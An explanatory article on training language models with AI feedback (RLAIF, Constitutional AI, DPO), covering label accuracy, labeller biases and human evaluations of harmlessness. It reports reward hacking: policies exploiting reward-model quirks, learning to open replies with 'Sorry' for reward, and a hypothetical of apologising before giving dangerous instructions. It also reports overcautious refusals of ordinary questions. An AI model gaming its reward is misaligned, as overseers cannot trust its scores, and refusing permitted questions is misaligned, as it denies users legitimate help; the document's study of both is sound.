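# Using AI feedback to generate training labels for harmlessness: the evidence on toxicity and hallucination reduction

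## What does it mean to train a model on another model's judgments?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a way of training a language model in which a second language model, instead of a person, judges which of the first model's answers are better. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and has then been trained on example answers to questions (supervised fine-tuning). The resulting model, called the supervised baseline, can hold a conversation, but it may also insult people, explain how to commit crimes and make things up.

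More example answers can only partly fix this. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as harmlessness or tone have no single correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains on people's comparisons. RLAIF uses the same procedure but has a model make the comparisons. The name comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote a short list of principles in plain English and had a model apply them, with no human labels for harm.

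AI feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey above, puts the 2026 price of one comparison at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. Leading developers now use the method routinely. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

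### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, answers twice. The two answers differ because a language model draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. In answer A, the model declines and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, while in answer B it recommends some software.

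The developer then gives the prompt and both answers to the labeller, the model whose judgments will become training data. In the Constitutional AI experiments, the labeller received the conversation, one principle (for instance, to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say), the two options marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The label comes from the probability that the labeller assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. If it gives "A" 0.56 and "B" 0.24, with the remainder spread over other continuations, dividing each by their sum yields 0.7 and 0.3. This pair of numbers is a soft label, while a hard label would record only that A won. Because the order of the answers can sway a labeller, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged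 the results.

Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspected that this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated (answers it gave a probability of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time). The advantage shrinks when the labeller writes out its reasoning before it chooses, as labellers now commonly do. Having just written a case for one answer, the labeller gives that answer nearly all the probability, so the soft label is almost the same as a hard one. As a crude fix, Bai and colleagues squeezed every such label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. They report, as an impression rather than a measured effect, that the trained models then gave fewer extreme responses.

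Many such labels go into fitting a reward model, which takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a score. (In Constitutional AI there were 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so even the founding experiment was a hybrid.) Only the gap between two scores means anything, since adding five points to every answer would change no comparison. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. The logistic function turns this gap into a predicted probability that A is better:

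σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a number close to 1. For a hard label in favour of A, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is −log σ(d). For the soft label of 0.7 to 0.3 it is a weighted sum of both possibilities:

loss = −[0.7 × log σ(d) + 0.3 × log σ(−d)]

| Score gap d | Predicted probability that A is better | Loss, soft label 0.7 | Loss, hard label |
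|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.02 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 0.85, where the reward model's prediction matches the labeller's 0.7. The loss rises again if the prediction goes above 0.7. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on this pair alone would keep pushing the two scores apart, however uncertain the labeller was.

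Now the policy itself can change. It writes fresh answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In the standard version the labeller plays no part at this stage. (Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the labeller rates each fresh answer from 1 to 10 during training.)

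The trouble is that a reward model is an imperfect copy of the labeller's judgment, and the policy will drift towards whatever it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is now than under the starting model. With β set to 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times likelier loses 0.3 points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out where this objective leads. The best possible policy is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A little arithmetic on that formula is sobering. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by half a point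 ends up about 150 times likelier, relative to its rivals, than it ought to be.

A policy can learn to exploit quirks of its reward model, so that the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called over-optimisation. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), looked for it using human labels. The team split its comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored the policy's answers with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was by then exploiting quirks of that reward model.

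Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the best policy, which reweights the starting model by reward, and solved it for the reward. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this expression for the score in the hard-label loss lets the policy learn directly from the preference labels. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly where the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, since the policy doesn't need to generate new answers during training. The method works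 the same whether the labels come from people or from a model.

### Criticism in place of a choice

AI feedback can also take the form of written criticism, which Constitutional AI used before any comparisons. A model trained only to be helpful answered the wifi question by recommending an app it had made up. The developers then used a fixed instruction to have the model identify ways in which its answer was harmful, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer accordingly, it advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. The developers paired the rewrite with the original question, left out the criticism, and used the pair as an example for supervised fine-tuning. They ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.

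It is less clear that the criticism itself does much. When Bai and colleagues skipped it and told the model to rewrite its answer directly, small models' rewrites were more harmful, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable, at least by a reward model's scores. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewrites were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

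The two forms are easy to combine. Constitutional AI started the reinforcement learning described above from the model trained on rewrites. A newer related method, which Lambert says spread in 2024 and 2025, uses rubrics. A model writes a checklist for each prompt, and a labeller scores the answers against it.

### Three kinds of bad answer

People who say that AI feedback makes models "safer" may mean that the model stops helping with harmful requests, that it stops producing toxic language (rude, hateful or abusive text), or that it hallucinates less. A model hallucinates when it states as fact something that is false or that its source does not support.

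Researchers often collect harmful help and toxic language under one label, which makes them easy to confuse. In Anthropic's human-feedback work, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke either kind of response, such as help planning a bank robbery or abusive language, and put both into the same harmlessness data. But a toxicity classifier would pass a polite guide to robbing a bank because it contains no toxic words, and a refusal can be toxic if it insults the user, so a drop in one measure is not evidence of a drop in the other.

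Hallucination differs from both because it can only be defined relative to something outside the answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address, its answer contradicts the passage but is true of the real world. Whether that is a hallucination depends on whether the test treats the passage or the real world as authoritative. The paper's definition also excludes claims that can't be checked against the chosen reference, whereas research on summaries usually counts any unsupported claim. Two studies can therefore report quite different hallucination rates for the same text.

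This matters for training because a labeller can recognise some faults from the text alone but not others. Slurs are visible in the text, and so usually are instructions for breaking into a network, although recognising a dangerous chemical recipe may take some expertise. One of the same paper's examples is the false statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The statement is fluent and polite, so a labeller has to know already that Jon Fosse won, or look it up. Errors in a summary are easier to catch when the labeller has the original article, because it can at least check the summary against it.

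There is some evidence that models judge safety more accurately than factuality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and AI labellers by having them pick the one good answer among four. All 21 of the leading systems it lists scored higher on safety prompts than on factual ones, by margins from about 4 points to more than 23. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 88% on safety and 76% on factuality. The two sets contain different questions, and some of the false answers came from models told to make subtle errors, so part of the gap may exist because the factuality test was harder.

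Human labellers also miss factual errors. Anthropic's researchers did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. In one test, a reward model trained on such labels gave a much higher score to a confident explanation that 250 electoral votes are enough to win an American presidential election (the real number is 270) than to an honest "I don't know". Replacing people with a model does not create this problem, and whether it helps depends on what the model knows.

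### Labellers and judges

The labeller provides labels during training, and the judge grades the finished policy's answers afterwards. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the labeller and people as the judges. Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge too, so the same model or close relatives can fill both roles.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise largely averages out over thousands of labels, but bias does not. If a labeller consistently favours long answers, or answers in its own style, the reward model learns that preference and the policy is trained to satisfy it. A judge with the same preference will then record an improvement. Human judges are a better check, but a model can still influence what they see. Lee and colleagues relied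 partly on a language model's verdicts to decide which version of each policy to show to people.

What the judge compares also matters. Comparing the trained policy with the supervised baseline shows whether training on AI labels is better than no preference training. It doesn't show how AI labels compare with human ones, which might have worked as well or better. Testing that requires two policies with the same starting model, prompts, answer pairs and training method, one trained on AI labels and the other on human labels. A tie between them would still be good news for developers, because AI labels are cheaper.

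The dialogue experiments of Lee and colleagues come close to this design, because they used the same existing answer pairs once with the original human choices and once with choices by PaLM 2. Constitutional AI does not come close, because its AI-feedback models started from a model already trained on rewrites, while the human-feedback models they were compared with did not. The human labels also dated from a period when crowdworkers simply picked the more harmful of two answers, which tended to favour evasive replies, whereas the AI judges were instructed to mark evasive replies down. If the AI-feedback model does better under those conditions, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the labels.

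## How accurate are AI labels for harm?

Researchers can test AI labels before training on them. They take pairs of answers that people have already compared, have the AI choose between them without seeing the people's choices, and count how often the two match. Guessing would match half the time. The score also depends on whose choices count as correct. In the two best-known studies, Anthropic used its own researchers' judgments, while Google used those of crowdworkers.

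### Comparisons written by researchers

Bai and colleagues had 221 conversations from an earlier project, each ending in two answers that Anthropic's researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By 2022 models picked the better answer in well over 90% of these, so the comparisons did little to distinguish good labellers from mediocre ones. The team wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms. In some, the worse answer was harmless but evasive, so a labeller that simply rewarded refusals would score lower.

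Larger models did better on the full set of 438. Accuracy rose considerably when the model reasoned step by step before choosing, though mainly in the larger models, and averaging over five separate pieces of reasoning added a little more. Bai and colleagues compared these labellers with reward models they had trained on several hundred thousand human labels. With reasoning, the largest labeller, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), was coming close to the reward models' accuracy. The team expected still larger labellers to compete with the reward models.

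In a separate test, models read 254 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke an AI assistant, and decided whether the assistant had behaved harmfully. Reasoning again helped a good deal, as did worked examples in the prompt. The cases were clear-cut by design, because the team kept a conversation only if the crowdworker who held it and an independent reviewer had both given it the lowest or the highest possible score for harm.

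Bai and colleagues also used the researchers' questions to check the calibration that soft labels depend on. The 52-billion-parameter labeller was reasonably well calibrated, at least when it answered without reasoning first. Its mistakes should therefore be mostly on pairs where it gave the answer it preferred a probability of around 0.55, and such pairs have only a weak effect on the reward model. But the questions did not come from the answers a labeller compares during training, so its calibration on those could be worse.

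### Agreement with crowdworkers

Lee and colleagues sampled roughly 4,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of the training set, from the harmlessness data that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They converted each soft AI label into a choice between the two responses and counted how often it matched the crowdworkers' choice. Labels from PaLM 2 Large, their largest labeller, matched on 69.2% to 72.1% of pairs, depending on which of ten prompts they used.

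The best prompt was one of the simplest. It introduced the labeller as an expert rater of harmful responses, showed two worked examples (one about embezzlement and one about ransomware) and asked for the *more* harmful answer, which was then marked as the rejected one. Without the examples, agreement fell to 69.4%. Asking the labeller to reason before answering raised agreement by about one percentage point when the prompt had no examples. Reasoning made no difference with a prompt that gave detailed instructions, and it lowered agreement by around two points when that prompt also included worked examples. With 4,000 pairs, chance can move any of these figures by nearly a point and a half, so the exact ranking of the prompts means little.

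Reasoning helped surprisingly little here, given how much it helped Bai and colleagues. This may be because their questions had answers that a careful author had thought through, and reasoning helps a model find such answers. It may be less useful for predicting which of two replies a crowdworker happened to pick.

Agreement was higher on summaries of Reddit posts, at up to 78.0%. But Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs that the human rater had judged confidently and didn't filter the harm data this way, so the difference doesn't show that harm is harder to judge. They also tested the effect of labeller size on the summaries but not on the harm data.

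| Labeller | Agreement with people on summaries | Same position chosen after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 56% |

The right-hand column measures answer-order bias. It gives the share of pairs on which the labeller chose the same position after the two answers were swapped, and therefore chose a different answer. The smallest model did this on more than half of the pairs, nearly always choosing the second position. When the largest model did this, it tended to choose the first.

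Averaging the labels from the two orders corrects for position bias. Suppose a labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for A. A labeller that ignored the content and always gave 0.9 to the first answer would average (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, which carries no information. Averaging requires twice as many calls to the model and can't show which answer is better if the labeller ignored the content, but it turns a confident wrong label into a weak one.

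Answer order may explain most of PaLM 2 Extra Small's lower accuracy. Suppose, as a crude assumption, that the averaged label is right half the time on pairs where the labeller chose the same position in both orders. To reach the totals in the table, PaLM 2 Large must then have been right on about 84% of the remaining pairs and Extra Small on about 79%, which narrows the gap from 15 points to five.

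### When people disagree with each other

A score of 72% is better than it sounds, because people often disagree about harm. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers compared answers for safety and helpfulness separately, and agreed with each other on 66.5% of the safety comparisons and 69.0% of the helpfulness ones. Agreement fell to 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference. For the data that Lee and colleagues used, the closest figure comes from Bai and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. That average isn't specific to harm, and Anthropic had selected its workers for how well they wrote rather than for how well their choices matched other people's.

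Careful recruitment seems to help. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used contractors who had passed a screening test, partly on how well they recognised harmful text. These contractors then agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, though the comparisons covered general quality, not just harm.

Disagreement between people limits the score that any labeller can reach. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each person finds it with probability p, making mistakes independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

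agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For agreement of 66.5%, p comes to about 0.79. A labeller that was never wrong would therefore match a single person's label only 79% of the time, because the person would be wrong in the other 21%. In general, a labeller that is right with probability q matches the person's label with probability

match = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

On these assumptions, a labeller that matches human labels 72% of the time is right about 88% of the time, which is more often than the people it is checked against. If people agreed with each other 63% of the time, the highest match a perfect labeller could reach would be lower still, at about 75%.

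Lee and colleagues trained a small reward model on crowdworkers' harm labels, and it predicted the crowdworkers' choices on new pairs only 72.1% of the time. The same model trained on AI labels was right 69.7% of the time. Switching to AI labels reduced accuracy much more for helpfulness, from 76.0% to 67.8%.

But the 0.88 depends heavily on the assumption that the labeller and the crowdworkers make mistakes independently. If they share a bad habit, they will agree more often without being right more often. A labeller that shared these crowdworkers' leaning towards evasive replies would score higher on their data, and one that marked such replies down would score lower. The 0.88 is therefore not an estimate of PaLM 2's accuracy, but it does show how little can be concluded from 72% agreement when the crowdworkers agree with each other only two times in three.

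Forcing a choice between two answers also creates disagreement. Lee and colleagues noticed that many pairs contained two equally safe answers, and when they evaluated their trained models, they had people rate the harmlessness of each answer separately instead of ranking them. If both answers are safe, people and AI labellers will each pick one more or less arbitrarily, which lowers the agreement figure but probably does little harm in training.

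### Small labellers can be worse than chance

In the results so far, the labeller did better than chance, but *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) showed that this isn't guaranteed. They had two versions of LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, label pairs of answers for harm using Anthropic's 16 principles. The versions had 7 and 30 billion parameters, and neither had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers tested the labels indirectly, by training a reward model on each set and checking it against 2,000 human-labelled pairs from the same Anthropic data.

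They compared this with their own method, in which no model judges the answers. For each pair, the model writes one answer after a prompt that describes the reply as, for example, harmless, and another after a prompt that describes it as harmful. The method automatically labels the first answer as better.

| Source of the harm labels | 7-billion model | 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the pair | 35.6% | 45.7% |
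| Model judges the pair, with worked examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |
| Label follows from the prompts | 52.4% | 55.9% |

*Agreement with human harm labels of reward models trained on each set of labels, from Yang and colleagues.*

A score of 35.6% is well below chance. A reward model trained on random labels would score about 50%, and on 2,000 pairs random variation would rarely move that by more than two points. This reward model must have learned a real pattern that led it to choose the wrong answer more often than not. Reversing all of its choices would have given 64.4%. The labeller did have some ability to compare answers, since its helpfulness labels produced a reward model that agreed with people 60.6% of the time.

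Yang and colleagues suggest a few causes. Several of the principles cover helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and a helpful answer to a bad request is often the harmful one. A small model may also react to individual words, picking the worse answer when asked which is "less harmful" because the question contains the word "harmful". The human labels may contain errors too.

Yang and colleagues also tested the labels separately from the pairs. They kept the pairs from the contrasting prompts, had LLaMA relabel them, and trained one policy on each set of labels. GPT-4 found the policy trained on the original labels less harmful in 86% of comparisons when the labeller had 7 billion parameters, and in about 55% when it had 30 billion. The smaller model was much better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart afterwards, but most of this difference disappeared at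 the larger size.

Better agreement with people didn't guarantee a better model. Worked examples raised the 30-billion-parameter labeller's agreement with people from 45.7% to 57.0%, but the policy trained on those labels reused the same few phrases. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and said that it wasn't sure how it could help. Yang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the worked examples, which dealt only with harmlessness. Without them, the labeller produced a reasonably harmless policy, although its reward model agreed with people less often than chance.

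### Newer labellers and harder pairs

Instruction training and larger models have made the worst of these failures avoidable. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B, a much later model in the same family, as the labeller. It tested two ways of prompting the labeller and used the labels to train reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With a prompt in the style of Constitutional AI, the reward model agreed with people on 57% of harm pairs. When the labeller reasoned first and saw each pair in both orders, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, agreement was 71%. This 14-point difference fell to four points with a smaller reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

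Accuracy still depends on how difficult the comparison is. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on the summary data, where human raters had recorded how sure they were, using 500 pairs at each of four confidence levels. As expected, the model's accuracy fell as the raters' confidence fell. Part of the fall comes from the human labels, which are presumably less reliable when the rater was unsure. Lin and colleagues did not run the same test on harm, where it would be useful because developers care most about borderline requests.

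To fix this, they relied less on the labeller. Three quarters of their pairs were labelled without its judgment, because at least one answer came from a prompt that asked for a good or a bad reply. The easiest pairs combined a deliberately good answer with a deliberately bad one, and the intermediate pairs combined an ordinary answer with one or the other. The labeller judged only the remaining quarter, in which both answers were ordinary. The reward model trained on all the pairs in order of difficulty and reached 77% agreement on harm, close to the 79% ceiling calculated above.

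Labels assigned in this way can also be wrong if the model fails to write as asked. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o check the intermediate pairs. For harm, it rated the supposedly worse answer as better in about 12% of the pairs written by the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, 4% to 6% of those by the 8-billion Llama, and under 2% of those by the 32-billion Qwen2.5. This check is limited because it uses an AI labeller to test a method meant to avoid using one.

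Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover a simpler task, in which the model reads one answer and decides whether it is harmful or breaks a stated rule. The researchers used these models as judges to grade other models, but a labeller that scores single answers does the same task.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people and an AI judge decided whether 90 answers showed a particular violation. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. For *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that take in sound and images, five AI judges voted on 500 answers. Their majority vote matched that of three trained annotators on 92.2% of decisions, which included whether the model had understood the request and whether it had refused. Agreement was lowest on whether the answer was harmful,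 which the researchers attributed to implicit harms, where the text contains nothing openly dangerous.

These figures are not directly comparable with 72%, because many single answers are plainly harmful or plainly fine, while it may be unclear which of two similar answers is more harmful. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs, which allows a closer comparison. Excluding cases where it declined to choose, GPT-4 agreed with people on 71% to 76% of harm comparisons, about the same as PaLM 2.

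A yes-or-no label also depends on where the cutoff is set. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o scored answers for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 86% of 400 answers. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 4 lowered the paper's main result, averaged over seven models, from 74.5% to 59.5%. Two small models accounted for most of the drop because they often produced borderline text.

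*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a finding by Schwinn and colleagues, from the same year, that AI judges of harm can perform close to chance on the unusual material that red-teaming produces. Developers get many of their prompts for harmlessness training from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers. A labeller that does well on ordinary examples may therefore be least reliable on the examples that matter most for this training.

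### Random errors and shared errors

An agreement figure measures how often the labeller is wrong, but not whether its errors have anything in common, which can matter more for training.

Take 10,000 pairs in which one answer is harmful and the other is not, and suppose that the labeller gets 30% of them wrong. If those errors are random, the harmless answer wins 7,000 times and the harmful one 3,000 times. The preference signal, meaning the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, has shrunk from 1 to

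1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4

but it still points the right way. The reward model will learn a smaller gap between the two scores than it should, and it will need more examples. Because the uncertainty in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, a signal 0.4 times as strong takes about 1 / 0.4², or six times, as many labels to detect with the same confidence. AI labels cost so little that developers can simply buy them.

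Suppose instead that the labeller is biased towards answers that apologise. In 3,000 of the pairs, the harmful answer says it is sorry to hear about the user's trouble and then gives the dangerous instructions, while the harmless answer only declines. The labeller chooses the harmful answer in all 3,000 of these pairs and labels the rest correctly.

| | Random errors | Liking for apologies |
|---|---|---|
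| Correct on the 3,000 pairs with a harmful apology | 70% | 0% |
| Correct on the other 7,000 pairs | 70% | 100% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% |

Both labellers score 70%, but a reward model trained on the second set can fit every label by learning to score apologies above everything else. Training on 100,000 labels would strengthen this rule. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because a policy earns a higher reward for apologising and then giving dangerous instructions than for refusing without an apology. This can make such answers more common, even if they were rare in the original data.

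When Yang and colleagues wrote the prompts for generating their contrasting answers, they first included many references to politeness. The policy soon learned to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward, so they removed many of those references. The error came from their instructions, not from a judging model, but training on more pairs made with the same prompts would have produced the same habit.

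Answer-order bias is a fairly mild problem if the order of the answers is random. A preference for the second position is then unrelated to the answers' content, so across many pairs it acts like random error, even before it is averaged out. Reordering doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because length is a property of the answer itself. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to find and switch off the internal signals behind both preferences in openly available models, but the method requires knowing which bias to look for.

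Asking several models to vote removes errors they make independently, but not errors they share. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, GPT-4o agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 92.1% of the answers both had scored, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 89.8%, but with the human annotator on only 86.0%. The annotator may have been careless, or the three models may have similar blind spots because they learned from much of the same text. With a single annotator, there is no way to tell. To find out, a developer would need several careful people to review the answers on which the models agree with each other but disagree with the annotator.

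## Did people find the trained models less harmful?

Label accuracy matters because the labels affect the policy's behavior, and the most direct way to measure that effect is to have people judge the policy's answers. Anthropic did this in 2022 and Google in 2023. Both reported that people found a model trained on AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human labels. The models are long obsolete and neither comparison was entirely fair, but the experiments have different flaws, so each helps in interpreting the other.

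### How Anthropic trained its model

Bai and colleagues started with a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback only to be helpful. It usually gave harmful answers to harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke such answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these to bait earlier models, and a language model wrote the other 140,335 in imitation. The helpful-only model answered each prompt and then went through the four rounds of criticism and rewriting described earlier.

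This produced more than 730,000 rewrites. The team fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewrites from all four rounds, plus about 270,000 of the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful. The 16 principles overlapped a good deal. Most were instructions to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist or sexist, but one was about whether the answer was suitable for young children, and another was about whether it resembled what "a sensitive friend or therapist might say". Using more principles didn't improve the rewrites' harmlessness scores, but the team used all 16 because it expected them to make the rewrites more varied.

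The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each of the 182,831 prompts, and the labeller chose between them using a second list of 16 principles. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to these AI labels for harm and to human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other models entirely on human feedback. Every reinforcement learning run used the same set of about 1.28 million prompts, so the new model's prompts gave it no advantage.

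The new model had two versions. In one, the labeller picked an answer straight away, and in the other it reasoned first, which made its labels almost completely certain, so the team limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. This narrows the gap that the reward model is trained to put between its scores for the two answers. If the labeller gives the better answer probability p, the loss is lowest when that gap is the logarithm of p / (1 − p).

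| Probability given to the better answer | Score gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |

Bai and colleagues first tried a range of 0.2 to 0.8, which helped slightly, then 0.4 to 0.6, which helped more. A narrower range gives the policy less reward for exaggerating whatever the labeller rates highly. The usual safeguard against such exaggeration, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, was very weak. The team kept the settings from its earlier human-feedback paper, in which it had set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary.

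The limit probably also led the reward model to score differences in helpfulness as larger than differences in harm, because it applied to the AI labels for harm but not to the human labels for helpfulness, which stayed at 0 or 1. This imbalance alone could have made the policy's answers less extreme. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### Did the criticism matter?

In one published example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The helpful-only model recommended going when the store was busy and taking small items. Its first criticism correctly identified this as practical help with a crime, and the first rewrite advised against stealing and mentioned food banks. The second criticism called that answer perfect. By the fourth round, the criticism was that talk of illegality might be "too intense for young children", and the last rewrite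 no longer mentioned that theft is against the law.

Bai and colleagues found that the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. Still, a reward model trained on human harm labels gave each successive round a higher harmlessness score. A second reward model, trained on helpfulness labels, gave lower scores to each successive round. This is partly due to the prompts, because the most helpful answer to someone asking how to shoplift is advice on shoplifting.

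Leaving out the criticism clearly made rewrites worse only for small models, although the paper's introduction presents the benefit of criticism as a general finding. The evidence comes entirely from a reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues did not train a finished policy on rewrites made without criticism, so people never compared the two methods. The researchers kept the criticism mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. That is a reasonable motive, but the criticisms were often inaccurate, which makes them a poor guide to why a rewrite improved.

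### What the crowdworkers preferred

To compare the models, crowdworkers chatted with two at a time and picked the better of their two answers to each message. In the harmlessness test, they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, covering 24 versions of the models at different sizes and stages of training.

They converted the results to Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If D is one model's score minus the other's, people should prefer the first model's answer with probability

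win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. As with reward models, only differences between scores have any meaning.

Bai and colleagues published the scores as graphs. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, gives approximate values for the three main models in its summary, *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
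|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 120 | 110 |
| Human feedback on helpfulness and harm | 0 | 100 |
| Human feedback on helpfulness only | −50 | 145 |

In the harmlessness test, the Constitutional AI model led its closest human-feedback rival by 120 points, which means people would prefer it about 67% of the time. It led the helpful-only model by 170 points, a win rate of about 73%. On helpfulness, it was practically tied with its closest rival (a 51% win rate) and somewhat behind the helpful-only model (45%).

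Sampling error can't explain the 120-point difference in harmlessness. If the 8,135 comparisons were spread evenly, each of the 24 versions took part in roughly 680, and chance would typically move a version's win rate by about two percentage points, or 13 Elo points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because judgments from the same conversation are not independent. The 10-point lead on helpfulness could easily be chance. Anthropic nevertheless presented the work of Bai and colleagues to policymakers in April 2023 as a "win-win situation", with a model both more helpful and more harmless than one trained with standard RLHF.

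The crowdworkers also rated the model after training on rewrites but before reinforcement learning. They found it less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning with AI labels, they rated it less harmful than both. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the AI labels themselves reduced harm, because the same pool of workers judged both versions under the same instructions. The human labels added at this stage are unlikely to explain the improvement, since they rewarded helpfulness, which tends to make a model more willing to assist with bad requests. Having the labeller reason before labelling seemed to make the model slightly less harmful still, and slightly less helpful.

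### The human labels had a handicap

Comparing the new model with the human-feedback model is harder because the older human labels tended to favour evasive answers, whereas Anthropic now wanted an assistant that was "harmless but non-evasive". It therefore told the crowdworkers judging the models that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection.

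In the paper that introduced the older labels, Bai and colleagues noted that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score. They wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the person out of it. But the labels contained few examples of this. After each choice, the conversation continued from the *more harmful* answer, so the labels gave little indication of what a good reply would be beyond the first turn.

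The human-feedback model learned to be evasive, and the new judges marked it down for that. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, it apologised and said it could not respond. It also declined to suggest the best career path for a woman. The Constitutional AI model answered both questions. Neither refusal is harmful, but a judge following the instructions would mark both as losses on harmlessness.

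Bai and colleagues describe the new model as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" when they introduce these samples, but call it significantly more harmless in their main results. The first description may be more accurate.

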